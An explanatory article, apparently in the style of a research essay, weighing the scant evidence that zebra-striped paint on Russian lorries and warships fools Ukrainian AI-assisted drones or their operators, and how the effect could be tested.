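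Observers disagree about whom the paint on the warships is meant to deceive. Newdick says that ships based in Crimea received shading to break up their silhouettes, for the same purpose as the tyres. In RUSI's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships*, Sidharth Kaushal, a specialist in sea power, connects the paint with the threat from Ukrainian drone boats and describes how it could deceive a boat's human operator. The stripes are supposed to make a ship look smaller. This case is the closest to the original use of dazzle paint, because someone steering by a camera just above the waves sees mainly a silhouette, much as a submarine officer did through a periscope.

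### Why the reports settle so little

The accounts of the striped lorries infer Russia's intentions from photographs and bloggers' claims. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian report, attributes the link to the Hornet only to "available information". The explanation is plausible because the stripes appeared while drones were hunting lorries, but conspicuous paint can have other purposes. In 1944, Allied aircraft carried black and white stripes over Normandy so that their own side would not shoot at them. A photograph of a striped vehicle does not show which purpose the stripes serve.

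There is also less evidence than the number of articles suggests, because many of them rely on the same few pictures, the same paragraph from Defense Express and the same remark from Military Informant. Headlines can be more definite than the articles below them. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, ran the Telegraph's story under the headline *Грузовики россиян с "зебровым" камуфляжем заставляют украинские дроны с ИИ ошибаться* ("Russian lorries with 'zebra' camouflage make Ukrainian AI drones err"), but the article reports doubts about whether the camouflage works. UNIAN's headline about the dump truck says that the zebra pattern doesn't help, but a single lorry in a different disguise doesn't show that the stripes failed.

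Loss rates would be more informative, but none of the reports by RFE/RL, Newdick and France 24 compares losses of striped and plain lorries. Almost all of Tochnyi's 130 strikes happened before the stripes became known, and they cannot give a loss rate without the number of lorries on the roads.

Even with a full count, a small trial would prove little. Suppose, using invented figures, that drones hit 10 percent of plain lorries in a month and that Russia has striped 50. If the stripes did nothing, drones would hit five of these on average, but they would hit two or fewer about 11 percent of the time. A month with two losses would be weak evidence that the stripes work. Comparing striped lorries with plain ones would also be misleading if crews striped the lorries that used the most dangerous roads.

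The paint's successes are particularly hard to see. When a drone hits a striped lorry, Ukraine has a video it can publish. When the software misses one and nobody looks, Ukraine has no reason to know the lorry was there, and Russia knows only that it arrived, which it might have done anyway. Published footage would therefore show mostly the paint's failures, even if the paint worked well.

Engineers could answer part of the question away from the front by running a detector on pictures of the same lorry in plain green, in stripes and in another unfamiliar paint, such as solid white. If white worked as well as the stripes, the effect would come from unfamiliarity rather than the pattern. To measure any added danger to the crew, they would also have to show drone operators the same roads with and without the software's flags.

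None of the accounts describes a computer designing the stripes, the tyres or the outlines, and the materials look improvised, so these cases are poor evidence about adversarial patterns in the strict sense. Even if the striped lorries burn as often as the green ones, a pattern computed against the Hornet's own detector might do better. If the striped lorries survive more often, that would show that a conspicuous disguise can work in a war with human operators, but crews might get the same benefit from white paint without computing a pattern.
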